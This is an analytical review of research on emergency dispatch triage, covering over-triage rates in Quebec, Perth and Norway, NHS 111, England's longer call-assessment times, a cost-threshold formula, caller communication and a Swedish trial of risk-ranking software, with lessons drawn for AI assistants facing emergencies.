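Dispatch centres send many more urgent responses than patients turn out to need, largely on purpose, because a missed emergency can kill someone. How much over-triage is reasonable depends on the consequences of needless urgent responses and late ambulances, and on how common true emergencies are. Researchers have counted needless urgent responses fairly well but have measured their consequences only patchily.

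Bohm and Kurland found no consensus on tolerable rates of over-triage or under-triage. The American College of Surgeons recommends under-triage below 5% and over-triage of 25% to 35%, but *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* points out that this advice is mainly about when a hospital should call out its trauma team. Binks, Wallis and Stassen (2026), in *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, note that researchers in poorer countries still use these figures as a benchmark because they have nothing better.

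### Counting the false alarms

Nicoletta and colleagues compared the priorities call-takers assigned to 96,099 dispatches around Quebec City with the crews' later assessments. The dispatches came from the same five months of 2021, 2022 and 2023. Call-takers rated 79% of the calls urgent, according to the paper's tables (its abstract gives 61.8%, which does not fit the counts), but crews judged only 20% urgent. Sensitivity was therefore high, at 94.5%, but specificity was 25%, and 75.7% of the calls rated urgent were false alarms. The real share was probably higher, because the researchers left out 30,971 calls that ended in a cancellation or with the patient refusing to travel, and most of those patients were presumably in no great danger.

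The priorities still carried useful information, since the share of truly urgent patients fell at each step down the scale.

| Priority | Lights and sirens on the way | Calls | Truly urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Always | 2,970 | 49% |
| P1 | Always | 36,278 | 33% |
| P3 | Crew decides | 36,641 | 14% |
| P4 | Never | 8,879 | 6% |
| P7 | Never | 11,331 | 5% |

Results varied greatly by complaint. Call-takers rated all 11,183 chest-pain calls urgent, along with every call for breathing difficulty, stroke, seizures and unconsciousness. For falls, the most common complaint, the script separated urgent from non-urgent calls poorly. Crews found that 10% of the patients rated urgent were urgent, compared with 7% of those rated non-urgent. Falls produced 9,480 false alarms, about one in six of the total. Some of the paper's other percentages are based on very few patients. The paper lists overdose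 among the complaints with the most under-triage, at 11%, but this is 2 of the 18 patients whom call-takers rated non-urgent. They rated the other 2,108 overdose calls urgent.

Quebec's June 2023 revision raised the priority of most of the codes it affected. Between the 2022 and 2023 periods, call-takers' sensitivity rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and their specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. With one patient in five truly urgent, and assuming nothing else changed, that is about 2 more emergencies caught and 24 more false alarms per 1,000 calls, or roughly 11 false alarms for each extra emergency. The revision also made about 622 calls ineligible for a nurse-led scheme that finds other kinds of care for non-urgent callers.

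The paper reports that under-triage fell from 5.5% to 4.7% and over-triage rose from 75.1% to 77.7%. The 77.7% looks like an error, because the sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for 2023 imply about 76.7%, and only a value near that fits the three-year over-triage rate of 75.7%.

A dispatch system can have better specificity than another and still have a larger share of false alarms. *Association between ambulance dispatch priority and patient condition* (Ball, Williams and colleagues, 2016) gives the counts behind the Perth results, which cover 211,473 dispatches. Call-takers gave 111,485 of them the top priority, but only 5.8% of those dispatches were for time-critical patients, so 94% were false alarms. Perth's specificity, at 49%, was nearly double Quebec's, but its false-alarm share was higher because it defined time-critical patients narrowly.

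The Norwegian trauma study had a sensitivity of 85%, with the lowest specificity of the three (11%) and the lowest false-alarm share (62%). Its specificity is a poor guide to ordinary calls because the patients came from a trauma registry. The registry includes severely injured people however their calls were triaged, but it includes people with minor injuries mainly if a hospital called out its trauma team. Most callers with a sprained wrist who were rightly sent a slow ambulance are therefore missing. In this sample, low-priority patients were more likely to be severely injured than high-priority ones (47% against 38%), which is very unlikely to be true of injured callers in general.

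In the study, half of the false alarms were for transport accidents, while half of the missed severe injuries came from low-energy falls, such as a fall from standing height. Of the missed patients, 53% were over 66. Severely injured women had 81% higher odds than men of getting too low a priority, after adjustment for age, type of accident and severity. A service can evidently over-triage heavily and still miss a recognisable group of patients. If dispatchers were more cautious in general, they would send more ambulances to minor collisions, but if they asked a better question about old people who fall, they might find the patients whom the present criteria miss.

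### The protocol owners' reply

Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, responded to the Quebec study on behalf of the organisation that maintains MPDS. They argue that researchers should judge a priority by the patient's risk at the time of the call, not by what the crew finds later. By that standard, someone over 35 with chest pain and no other symptoms needs a prompt examination by an advanced crew, even if the crew then finds nothing wrong. They compare the dispatcher to a hospital triage nurse, who would not pick out the few sickest people at a glance and tell the others to go home.

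This is right in principle. If 30 of every 100 callers with chest pain are in danger and nobody can tell over the phone which 30, then sending help quickly to all of them may be the best decision, even though 70 of the responses will be false alarms. But the only way to check a claim about risk is to see what happened to many similar patients. Scott and colleagues use such evidence themselves when they say that higher codes go with sicker patients overall. The Quebec figures are the same kind of evidence, and they put the risk for a P3 caller at about 14%. The reply doesn't give a level of risk that would be too low for an urgent response, and without one, no number of false alarms could count against a protocol.

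The chest-pain example is also hard to interpret. Quebec's written criteria for crews list chest pain in anyone over 35 as a reason to treat a patient as unstable or potentially unstable, so a crew that found what the caller had described should have recorded the patient as urgent. But crews judged 70% of the chest-pain patients stable. Some were presumably younger or no longer in pain, but the paper does not report how many. The timing of the crews' assessments is a better argument for the protocol. Crews recorded stability just before the drive to hospital, after any treatment, so a diabetic patient who was barely conscious and recovered after treatment could count as a false alarm.

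Scott and colleagues also object that the study groups three levels together as "urgent", although MPDS recommends driving to the chest-pain patient in their example without lights and sirens. In the study's own figures, the false-alarm share falls from 75.7% to 66.2% if only P0 and P1 count as urgent. Quebec's ambulances must use lights and sirens at those two levels, so about two thirds of the obligatory lights-and-sirens runs still ended with a stable patient. This narrower definition would also exclude 32% of the truly urgent patients. With MPDS's standard levels instead of the province's, the false-alarm share is 74.7%.

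Their practical advice, to use more types of response, is more persuasive. Quebec has five for hundreds of codes. An 82-year-old with a suspected broken hip, for instance, can get one of three codes depending on how long she has been on the floor, because lying there does increasing damage. A wider choice of responses would reduce the resources used on each false alarm, even if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

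### What a false alarm costs

Crashes are the most dramatic harm from urgent driving, but they are rare. *Driving Ambulances Safely* counts 486 ambulance crashes that hurt or killed someone in Japan from 2009 to 2018, among 59.2 million dispatches. In American records of 19 million responses, ambulances on the way to a patient crashed 5.4 times per 100,000 runs with lights and sirens and 4.6 times without, and adjusting for other differences between the runs widens the gap. Those rates imply one extra crash per 40,000 to 125,000 urgent runs, so Quebec's 57,484 false alarms would have led to about one extra crash. The gap is much larger on the drive to hospital (17.1 against 7.0), but by then the crew has seen the patient and can choose how to drive.

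A cautious telephone service can also add to other services' work. NHS 111 is England's phone line for urgent problems that are not emergencies. Its call handlers have no clinical training and follow software called NHS Pathways, with nurses available for advice. In the pilot year, they referred 28% of the callers they triaged to a nurse, according to BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013). *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), a controlled study, used 36 months of records to compare four pilot areas with three areas that did not have the line. Ambulance incidents rose by 2.9% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 4.8%). According to The Conversation, this amounts to 24 extra incidents for every 1,000 calls to the line, or 14,500 extra a year for an ambulance service that attends 500,000 incidents annually.

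Visits to emergency departments did not change, so the study does not show that cautious triage sent more people to them. Total activity across urgent and emergency services rose by 4.7% to 12% a month, depending on the area. Emergency department visits may have held steady because many callers ignore the advice. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* cites work by Lewis and colleagues, who found that fewer than 70% of callers referred to an ambulance or an emergency department then went to an emergency department. Of the callers told to look after themselves, 11% were in an emergency department within 48 hours, and most of those had urgent needs.

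The online version of NHS 111 asks its questions with no human involved, which makes it the closest of these services to an AI assistant. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that 10% of 661,987 sessions in April 2024 ended with an ambulance, 11% with advice to get emergency treatment, and only 8% with self-care. These figures don't measure how often the software's recommendations were right.

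Over-triage probably does the most harm by tying up ambulances that other patients need. Nicoletta and colleagues describe times when a region has no ambulance left to send, and crews who get urgent calls during their breaks or at the end of a shift, but they did not measure how often false alarms caused these problems. England has better data because it changed how long call-takers may ask questions before sending anyone.

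### More time to ask

English ambulance services used to have at most 60 seconds to assess a call before the clock started on their response-time target, and nearly half of all calls had a target of eight minutes. Services therefore often sent several vehicles before knowing what was wrong, so that one would arrive in time, and then cancelled the others. From 2015, the Ambulance Response Programme let some services question callers for up to 180 seconds before sending help, and later up to 240.

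The extra time did not apply to the most urgent calls. If the answers to the three opening questions about breathing and consciousness suggested a cardiac arrest, call-takers sent a vehicle immediately. In data from four services, call-takers marked 2.4% of calls as immediately life-threatening at this stage, and these included 68% of the cardiac arrests, for which a few minutes' delay would be disastrous.

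*Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared four services that began using the extra time in October 2015 with four that kept the old rule. The table gives the changes relative to the old rule.

| | Immediately life-threatening | Other eight-minute calls | Lower-priority calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles assigned per 100 incidents | 10 fewer | 6 fewer | 12 fewer |
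| Median time from call to assigning a vehicle | 12 s longer | 60 s longer | 288 s longer |
| Median time from call to arrival | No change | No change | 149 s longer |
| Arrival time that 95% of calls beat | 9 s shorter each week | 167 s shorter at once, then 8 s each week | No change |

For the middle group, call-takers assigned a vehicle a minute later, yet help typically arrived no later and the longest waits became shorter, probably because more ambulances were free and nearby. Turner and colleagues estimate that the change would free 10,243 vehicles a week across England. They caution that each freed vehicle does not represent an hour saved, since many would have turned back before reaching the patient. They also report that the share of middle-group calls reached within the eight-minute target rose by 6.6 percentage points. They consider this a real gain even though the clock now started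 later, but the times measured from the start of the call are easier to trust.

Services made these savings by no longer sending vehicles that they would soon cancel, without reducing over-triage. In the main analysis, the share of calls rated urgent stayed the same, as did the share that staff resolved by telephone. Part of the improvement depended on lower-priority patients waiting longer, typically by two and a half minutes.

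The evaluators found no serious incident caused by the extra time, but they relied on weekly reports from the services, which would miss any harm that nobody connected with the delay. They chose 240 seconds as the best compromise. In the south-west, call-takers had finished assessing 56% of the middle group after 180 seconds, 72% after 240 and 81% after 300, so the second added minute helped fewer callers than the first. NHS England (2017) reports that nearly all of England had been piloting the 240-second limit since October 2016.

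### How likely must an emergency be?

A simple formula connects these costs to the decision about a single case. Let p be the probability that the case is an emergency, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing extra. Escalating leads to a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)F. Not escalating leads to a miss with probability p, so its average cost is pM. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

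(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of an emergency. Among cases just above that threshold, a service that applies it perfectly will still raise about 19 false alarms for every real emergency. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that triage is bad, and anyone who objects to it needs to say how much worse they think a miss is than a false alarm.

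We can use the formula in reverse to calculate how bad a miss would have to be to justify an urgent response to each group of patients in Quebec and Perth.

| Group of calls | Truly urgent | An urgent response pays if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec P0 | 49% | 1 |
| Quebec P1 | 33% | 2 |
| Quebec P3 | 14% | 6 |
| Quebec P4 | 6% | 15 |
| Quebec P7 | 5% | 21 |
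| Perth, top priority | 5.8% | 16 |
| Perth, lower priorities | 0.5% | 213 |

Quebec treats P3 as urgent and P4 as non-urgent, which makes sense if a miss is between 6 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The 2023 revision falls inside that range, at about 11 false alarms per extra emergency. The Perth factors are higher partly because emergencies as defined there are more serious, and so worse to miss. All of these figures are averages for whole priority levels, and some codes within P3 must carry much less than a 14% risk. Moving those codes down would free the most ambulances for the least added danger.

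Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such changes because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to escalating a case only when it is more than 50% likely to be serious. Binks and colleagues tried to reduce over-triage of abdominal complaints in South Africa's Western Cape, where only 9.5% of these patients were seriously ill. They used 11,012 past cases to build and test a decision tree based on age, bleeding, fever and whether the patient could walk. On the half kept for testing, the tree was 90.4% accurate, but it recognised only 107 of the 522 seriously ill patients, or 20.5%. A rule that called every patient mildly ill would have classified exactly as many cases correctly, 4,942 of 5,464. Binks and colleagues acknowledge the risk of under-triage and want further tests before anyone uses the tree.

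Both costs vary from call to call. Turner and colleagues review the research on response times and find that faster arrival improves survival in cardiac arrest, but that no study had shown this for emergency patients in general. In one British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, those who waited longer than eight minutes were no more likely to die. A late ambulance may still mean an hour of pain or a worse recovery, so M is above zero for these patients, but far smaller than for someone whose heart has stopped.

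The experts who redesigned England's call categories took both costs into account. They started from the length of delay that matters, from one minute for the top category to an hour or more for the lowest, and sorted codes partly by the patient's chance of being in cardiac arrest when the ambulance arrives. They would put a rare condition in a higher category than its risk alone warranted, because a few extra urgent runs hardly affect anyone else. Doing the same for a common complaint would slow the service for everyone, so F in the formula grows with the number of cases.

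An assistant needs a separate threshold for each action it can take. A user who doesn't need a poison line's number loses only a few seconds by seeing it, so even a small probability of an overdose justifies showing it. A handoff takes up a human's time, and a move to another model may also have drawbacks for the user, so both require stronger evidence.

### Rare emergencies and full queues

Most alarms from even a very good detector will be false if emergencies are rare enough. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, much better than any dispatch centre described here, and screens 100,000 conversations.

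| | One in 5 urgent | One in 1,000 urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 20,000 | 100 |
| Emergencies detected | 19,000 | 95 |
| False alarms | 800 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 96% | 9% |

The first column has roughly Quebec's proportion of urgent patients. People mostly use general-purpose assistants for everyday tasks, so the proportion of emergencies there is probably closer to the second column's, or even lower. A company that tested its detector on examples with one emergency in five would see almost no false alarms, then get about ten for every real case after launch.

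Under the threshold formula, acting on alarms that are right 9% of the time is still worthwhile if a miss is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed overdose is surely that much worse, at least while a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But false alarms do more harm once reviewers are busy.

Imagine one reviewer who can clear ten cases an hour on average. Cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and the reviewer takes them in order of arrival. In the standard model of such a queue, if *a* cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear *c*, the average wait before review is *a* / (*c*(*c* − *a*)) hours. With five arrivals an hour, the wait is 6 minutes, but with nine it is 54 minutes, even though the reviewer can still keep up on average. Cases arrive in clusters, and a reviewer with so little spare time takes hours to clear a backlog.

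Real emergencies wait in the same line, so if one of the nine hourly cases is real, that person waits almost an hour because of the eight false alarms. In the same model, each additional case adds a total of *a* / (*c* − *a*)² hours to the other users' waits. One more false alarm adds a combined 12 minutes at five arrivals an hour and 9 hours at nine an hour. An escalation threshold that was sensible on a quiet afternoon can therefore be much too low on a busy night.

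*Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* reports that nearly 3.7 million callers to NHS 111 in 2022, about 18% of the total, hung up before they reached an adviser. Slow answering is one suspected cause, but nobody has established why they hung up or how many of them were seriously ill.

Adding reviewers or using a more specific detector shortens the queue. A third remedy is to sort the cases again, as the English services did with their three opening questions. Suppose a quick second check picks out the one critical case among the nine that arrive each hour, and the reviewer takes it next after finishing the current case. In the same model, critical cases then wait about 6 minutes on average instead of 54, while the other eight wait about an hour, slightly longer than before. If the second check misses a real emergency, that case will also wait about an hour.

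## How do callers experience structured questioning?

English ambulance services freed up vehicles by giving call-takers more time to ask questions, but this helps only if callers can answer them. Most callers have little practice, since the average person contacts an ambulance service twice in a lifetime, according to an estimate cited by Kirby and colleagues.

Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Callers’ Needs in Crisis*, surveyed 253 people who had called 911 for a medical emergency. They also interviewed 12 callers and held design workshops with 12, three of whom had taken part in the earlier stages. Of the people surveyed, 88% rated communication with the call-taker as good or excellent, and 63% said the call-taker understood the situation right away. But only 29% reported no problems when asked to choose all that applied from a list.

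| Problem during the call | Callers | Share of all 253 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the location | 81 | 32% |
| Explaining the emergency aloud | 78 | 31% |
| Language barrier | 45 | 18% |
| Call-taker did not understand the situation | 41 | 16% |
| Help took too long to arrive | 34 | 13% |
| The wrong ambulance service came | 14 | 6% |

The paper reports lower percentages that do not match its counts. For example, it gives 46.7% for the 178 people who wanted their phone to share its location automatically, but 178 of 253 is 70%.

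Giving a location was hard even for people who knew roughly where they were. One workshop participant had just moved to New York and could see only one street name when the call-taker asked for the cross streets. The language figure is harder to interpret, because only 31 respondents rated their English as less than very fluent, so at least 14 of the 45 who reported a language barrier spoke it very fluently. They may have been calling on behalf of someone less fluent, or have filled in the paid online survey carelessly.

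Callers raised two other complaints only in the interviews and workshops, because the survey's list did not include them. Callers did not know whether an ambulance was coming or how long it would take, and those who rang for someone else struggled to supply a medical history. One participant remembered being asked many questions about a grandmother's health and being too stressed to answer any of them.

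After location sharing, the most popular additions were text chat (52%), video (36%), ambulance arrival times (30%) and live translation (27%). Location sharing also raised privacy concerns for the most people (46%), while only 11% had such concerns about arrival times. All 12 workshop participants rated arrival times as very useful. Some participants liked the idea of AI sorting incoming calls by urgency but wanted a person to check its decisions, since someone having a heart attack can sound calm. Zhang and colleagues recommend that any chatbot collecting information identify itself and pass the caller to a human on request.

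The survey's list of problems had no entry for irrelevant or repeated questions, and nobody chose "other", so the survey cannot show how many callers objected to the questioning itself. The sample was also unusual. Zhang and colleagues recruited respondents through two websites for paid survey work. Of the respondents, 84% had a degree and only five were 65 or older, although older people make up a large share of ambulance users.

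### Callers who explain too soon

Recordings show more directly how callers respond to a fixed set of questions. In 1984, a distressed man in Dallas rang 911 because his elderly mother was struggling to breathe or had stopped breathing. According to Park's BBC article, *The simple words that saves lives*, he and the dispatcher argued for several minutes about her condition, and he refused to answer many of the questions directly. Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988), in *When words fail*, studied the call using conversation analysis, which examines how people talk to each other turn by turn. They argue that the dispute, odd as it looks, grew out of ordinary conversational habits on both sides. The effect of a caller's words depends on when they are said and how the other person treats them.

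*Something really weird has happened* (2015) analyses another call with a tragic outcome. The caller was trying to report a danger, but attention kept shifting to details such as who she was, where she was and how she was involved. These two calls help explain how questioning fails, but individual disasters cannot show how often it fails.

*Hijacking the dispatch protocol* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) draws on a larger sample of 200 Perth calls from 2014 and 2015, all for patients whom the crew found in cardiac arrest. The MPDS script used there starts with the address and phone number before the call-taker says, "Okay, tell me exactly what happened." In 66 of the calls (33%), the caller gave the reason for calling before that prompt. Call-takers cut off ten of these callers before they could name the problem, and in 19 calls they gave no sign of having heard it.

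In one call, a young woman gave her address and, as the call-taker was reading it back, added that her mother couldn't breathe. The call-taker went on to the phone number. When the call-taker reached the scripted question about what had happened, the daughter described a collapse, funny noises and a seizure, but did not repeat that her mother couldn't breathe. Later the call-taker asked whether the mother was breathing. The daughter said her mother was finding it hard to breathe and, when asked again, said yes. As often happened in Stockholm, the call-taker did not ask whether the breathing was normal. The call-taker therefore missed the cardiac arrest and gave no resuscitation instructions, and the patient died.

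Explaining early also changes how callers interpret the scripted prompt. A woman who has already said that her husband has collapsed hears "tell me exactly what happened" as a request for more detail, so she starts with his asthma and his upset stomach. Others have nothing to add, and 15% of the 66 callers who had explained early began their answer with "I don't know", compared with 4% of the other 134. Call-takers recognised the cardiac arrest in 40 of the 66 calls, but Riou and colleagues don't report how many they recognised in the rest, so it is unclear whether explaining early makes recognition less likely.

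The opening questions that call-takers in England ask about breathing and consciousness cause similar trouble. In one call studied by Kirby and colleagues, the caller was outside a pub while the patient lay inside, and the call-taker asked about breathing three times before the caller admitted not knowing. Another caller answered "yes", then began to explain that the patient had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet, but the call-taker accepted the "yes" and moved on. Kirby and colleagues deliberately included some calls in which triage may have gone badly, so ordinary calls may run more smoothly. Even so, the researchers expect the same clash in all kinds of calls.

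Letting callers explain first would avoid much of this, and King County's guidelines do so by opening with a question about what the caller is reporting. However, it is unclear whether this improves triage. Riou and colleagues cite a comparison between Oslo, which uses criteria-based dispatch, and Richmond in the United States, which uses MPDS. The two centres did not differ significantly in how many cardiac arrests they recognised.

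### The wording of questions and instructions

A slight change in wording can affect how much a caller says. Perth's call-takers often say "what's happened" instead of the scripted "what happened". In an earlier analysis of 188 cardiac arrest calls, Riou's group found that callers asked "what's happened" had about four times the odds of giving a short report instead of a story (adjusted odds ratio 4.07, 95% confidence interval 2.05 to 8.28). Reports took 9 seconds, while stories took 18. The ambulance was on its way after 50 seconds when the caller gave a report and after 58 seconds when the caller told a story. The wording can account for only part of that 8-second difference, because some callers give a short report whichever version they hear.

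Wording seems to matter much more when the call-taker needs the caller to act. Riou, Ball and colleagues (*‘We're going to do CPR’*, 2018) compared how dispatchers introduced CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) in 424 calls where the dispatcher had recognised a cardiac arrest and the caller was with the patient.

| Dispatcher's wording | Callers who agreed to do CPR |
|---|---|
| "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |
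| "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |

Some of this gap may have come from the callers, because a dispatcher may be more likely to ask "do you want to" when the caller already sounds unwilling or is sure that the patient is dead. But the difference is large, and 25 of the 66 callers who first refused agreed after the dispatcher tried again, so at least some refusals were not firm. A script is probably most useful here, because it gives a frightened person a clear instruction instead of another decision. An assistant that asks a user who has taken an overdose, "Would you like to contact emergency services?", is using the wording that worked worst in Perth.

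### Frightened callers

*Barriers and opportunities in assessing calls to emergency medical communication centre* applied Clawson and Sinclair's score for callers' emotion and cooperation to Swedish recordings. The score has five levels, from ordinary conversation at 1 to hysteria at 5. Callers at levels 2 and 3 are worried or fairly upset but still cooperate, while those at level 4 shout and do not listen.

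The scale combines distress and cooperation in one score, although a terrified caller may still answer every question. It is also hard to apply consistently. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* reports that raters disagreed too much on the five levels, so the study switched to a simpler score based on signs of stress. Five raters then reached a kappa of 0.72 on 16 calls, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

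*Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a 2021 systematic review by Kirby's group, found that most callers are calm and cooperative. But calm callers are not always easier to triage. In one study in the review, dispatchers recognised cardiac arrest most often when callers were highly distressed (a score of 4 or 5). Callers may lose control when the patient looks dead, which would make their panic a useful sign. Another study found that a calm caller can falsely reassure the dispatcher, though others found that strong emotion left dispatchers uncertain. An assistant that reads typed messages can't hear tone of voice, so it has even less reason to take calm wording as a sign of safety.

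Open refusal to cooperate seems uncommon. In *Live video from bystanders’ smartphones to medical dispatchers in real emergencies*, a Danish study, dispatchers had no difficulty cooperating with the caller in 89% of 604 calls. They attributed difficulties to the caller's distress in 23 calls, a language barrier in 14 and trouble following instructions in 12. The daughter in Perth was not refusing to answer either, as she had volunteered the crucial fact and the call-taker had lost it.

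Repeating a question can calm a caller or provoke one. MPDS advises call-takers to repeat the same sentence if a caller is too distraught or distracted to answer, and Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that persistence and gentle redirection help with emotional outbursts. But when a call-taker in Perth asked a woman for her address, she said she thought her husband had just died, and the call-taker simply asked for the address again. The call-taker had typed "? husband dead" into the system, but the caller couldn't have known that. Riou and colleagues cite work by Svennevig showing that callers can become hostile when call-takers give no sign of having heard them, and saying "okay" before repeating the question would have taken less than a second.

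### What satisfaction surveys measure

Satisfaction scores record callers' opinions after the event, and a high score does not mean that callers trusted the service, answered its questions willingly or received the right priority. For the main survey of a scripted service, *Acceptability of NHS 111 the telephone service for urgent health care*, O'Cathain, Knowles and colleagues (2013) wrote to users of the four NHS 111 pilots in 2011. The table compares this survey with the Danish video study and a survey of non-urgent emergency callers by England's health regulator, the Care Quality Commission (2009).

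| People surveyed | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NHS 111 pilot users | 41% (1,769 people) | 73% very satisfied, 19% fairly satisfied |
| Non-urgent emergency callers, England | 45% (almost 4,000) | 73% rated their overall care excellent |
| Danish callers offered live video | 22% (111) | 99% very or extremely satisfied with the help |

More recent figures for NHS 111 are lower. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care / NHS 111 Patient Experience Survey, England* (2026) reports that 80.6% of respondents were very or fairly satisfied between October 2025 and March 2026, and the 2025 edition gives 79.3% for the same months a year earlier. The pilots served different callers in the line's first year, so the gap doesn't prove that the service has become worse.

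The pilot survey is one of the few to cover the questions themselves. Half of users strongly agreed that the questions were relevant, and 63% strongly agreed that the staff were helpful. Relevance was the only aspect to draw more negative written comments (78) than positive ones (38). One user said that the operator had apologised for reading out an irrelevant checklist. Another objected to having to discuss the problem with one person and then again with someone more qualified.

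Some of these users had called their doctor's out-of-hours service and were automatically transferred to NHS 111. They were less satisfied than direct callers with nearly everything, but the difference was not statistically significant for the relevance of the questions. Complaints about irrelevant questions therefore probably reflect more than disappointment at not reaching a doctor. O'Cathain and colleagues also had experts listen to recordings, who likewise found questions that seemed irrelevant.

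Low response rates are a reason for caution, though one known bias is small. In the pilot survey, 20% of respondents reported an ambulance referral and 10% reported advice to look after themselves, compared with 11% and 30% in the service's records. Reweighting the published answers to match the records lowers the share who found the advice very helpful, 65%, by less than one percentage point. It is harder to tell whether unhappy people in each group were less likely to reply. To check for this bias in a Dutch survey, researchers phoned 100 people who had not returned a questionnaire. *Patient satisfaction with out-of-hours primary care in the Netherlands* reports that they reached 63, of whom about 71% said they were satisfied or very satisfied.

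Surveys can also miss whole groups. The Care Quality Commission's *Ambulance survey of 'Hear and Treat' callers 2013/14* covered people who received telephone advice after calling 999, and had a better response rate, 55%. But it excluded callers with severe mental health problems, whose experience would be especially relevant to an assistant that handles messages about suicide.

Satisfaction also depends on the care callers are given. In the NHS 111 pilots, 76% of those referred to an ambulance found the advice very helpful, compared with 52% of those told to contact their own doctor. The Dutch patients gave an average score of 75 after visiting a doctor at the centre and 66 after telephone advice alone. A service could therefore raise its satisfaction score by over-triaging more callers, who would seldom know that they hadn't needed the ambulance. The pilots increased ambulance incidents,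 and most users were happy with the service.

Whether people act on the advice is a better measure of their trust. In the pilot survey, 86% said they had followed all of it. Of the 165 people who gave a reason for not doing so, only 35 said they disagreed with it, and about as many felt unable to follow it, so compliance is still an imperfect measure. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to hospital records, which are more reliable than what people remember or admit. Some callers who went to an emergency department against advice may have become more ill after the call, but others probably did not believe they could safely stay away.

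### Remedies and the few tests of them

Evidence on callers' experience is much more limited than evidence on accuracy. The Quebec and Perth accuracy studies together covered about 300,000 dispatches, while the largest of these wording studies had 424 calls, all for cardiac arrests. One research group did most of the work on Perth's opening prompt. None of the wording studies randomly assigned callers to different wordings, although a centre could do that cheaply.

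Repeating the caller's own words is a promising remedy. In seven of the Perth calls, the call-taker dropped the scripted prompt and said something like "so your husband's collapsed?" The callers all treated this as a request for confirmation and answered briefly, and one added that the patient was not breathing. But MPDS auditors count a missing scripted question as a moderate deviation, and the protocol forbids leading questions. The ban on leading questions makes some sense, because a frightened caller may agree to a summary that is slightly wrong. Riou and colleagues consider seven calls too few to justify changing the script.

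In *What Happened?*, an article in the protocol organisation's own journal, Braunschweiger (2022) suggests a compromise in which the call-taker acknowledges what the caller has said but still asks the question. In the article's example, the call-taker tells a man that paramedics are being sent, repeats his statement that his wife is having an allergic reaction, and then reads out the prompt in full. Braunschweiger offers this as advice and does not report testing it.

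Kirby and colleagues propose that call-takers greet the caller quickly, warn that several questions are coming and stress that fast, accurate answers matter. They have not tested this either. The extra words would add a few seconds to every call, so they would have to prevent at least that much delay overall.

Kirby and colleagues also describe a Danish attempt to simplify the script. Call-takers were to ask whether the patient was conscious and breathing normally, and to start resuscitation instructions if both answers were no. Among 209 patients after the change, call-takers reached the essential questions no sooner than before. They were free to ignore the new procedure, and nobody has established whether they did so or why. Gerwing, Steen-Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a training intervention for improving alignment*, tried training Norwegian operators instead. This was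 a pilot study of communication behaviours, so even a clear improvement would not show whether triage became more accurate.

Telling callers that help is on its way may reassure them. Zhang and colleagues cite research on text-message services for reporting safety problems, which found that users felt more secure and supported when they received timely, informative updates. But the reassurance has to be true, and under England's rules, a caller who suspects that the questions are holding up the ambulance may be right. An assistant with no connection to an emergency service can't promise help, but it can tell the user to call for an ambulance first and explain that it will help the person who answers to know how many tablets were swallowed and when.

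## What happened when AI was put to work in dispatch centres?

Dispatch centres use AI either to advise their staff or to speak to callers. Researchers have run two randomised trials of the advisory software, which changed what dispatchers did in Sweden but made little difference in Denmark. Software that speaks to callers has spread much faster, mainly on non-emergency lines, but centres have published very little about the emergencies it misses.

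### Choosing between waiting patients

Suppose an ambulance in Uppsala becomes free while two patients are waiting. A nurse has decided that both need an ambulance, but without lights and sirens, and the dispatcher must choose who gets it first. Spangler and colleagues studied 1,245 such situations at two Swedish dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024, in a trial called MADLAD. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on a screen, and the software ranked them by predicted risk. It then, at random, either marked the patient with the highest risk or hid the ranking. Either way, before sending the ambulance, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls.

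The model behind the ranking is not a language model. It uses gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Of its 2,367 inputs, 1,432 were words and word pairs from the free-text notes on the call and 861 were answers to the centres' standard questions. The rest included age, sex, location and the time of the call. The researchers trained it on past patients to predict four outcomes:

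- an abnormal finding when the crew first checked the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness
- a drive to hospital with lights and sirens
- treatment by the crew, or a call ahead to the hospital
- admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days

The risk score combined these predictions with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

The researchers judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the model had not been trained to predict. They calculated it from the first vital signs recorded after the call. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients' scores were equal.

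| How the first patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers who could not see the ranking | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers who could see the ranking | 68.3% |
| Always the patient ranked highest (estimated) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers working without the ranking beat chance by only 6.8 percentage points. Seeing the ranking raised that margin to 12.6 points, and always following it would have raised the margin to 16.5. The dispatchers also decided faster, with the median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance falling from 202 seconds to 96, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

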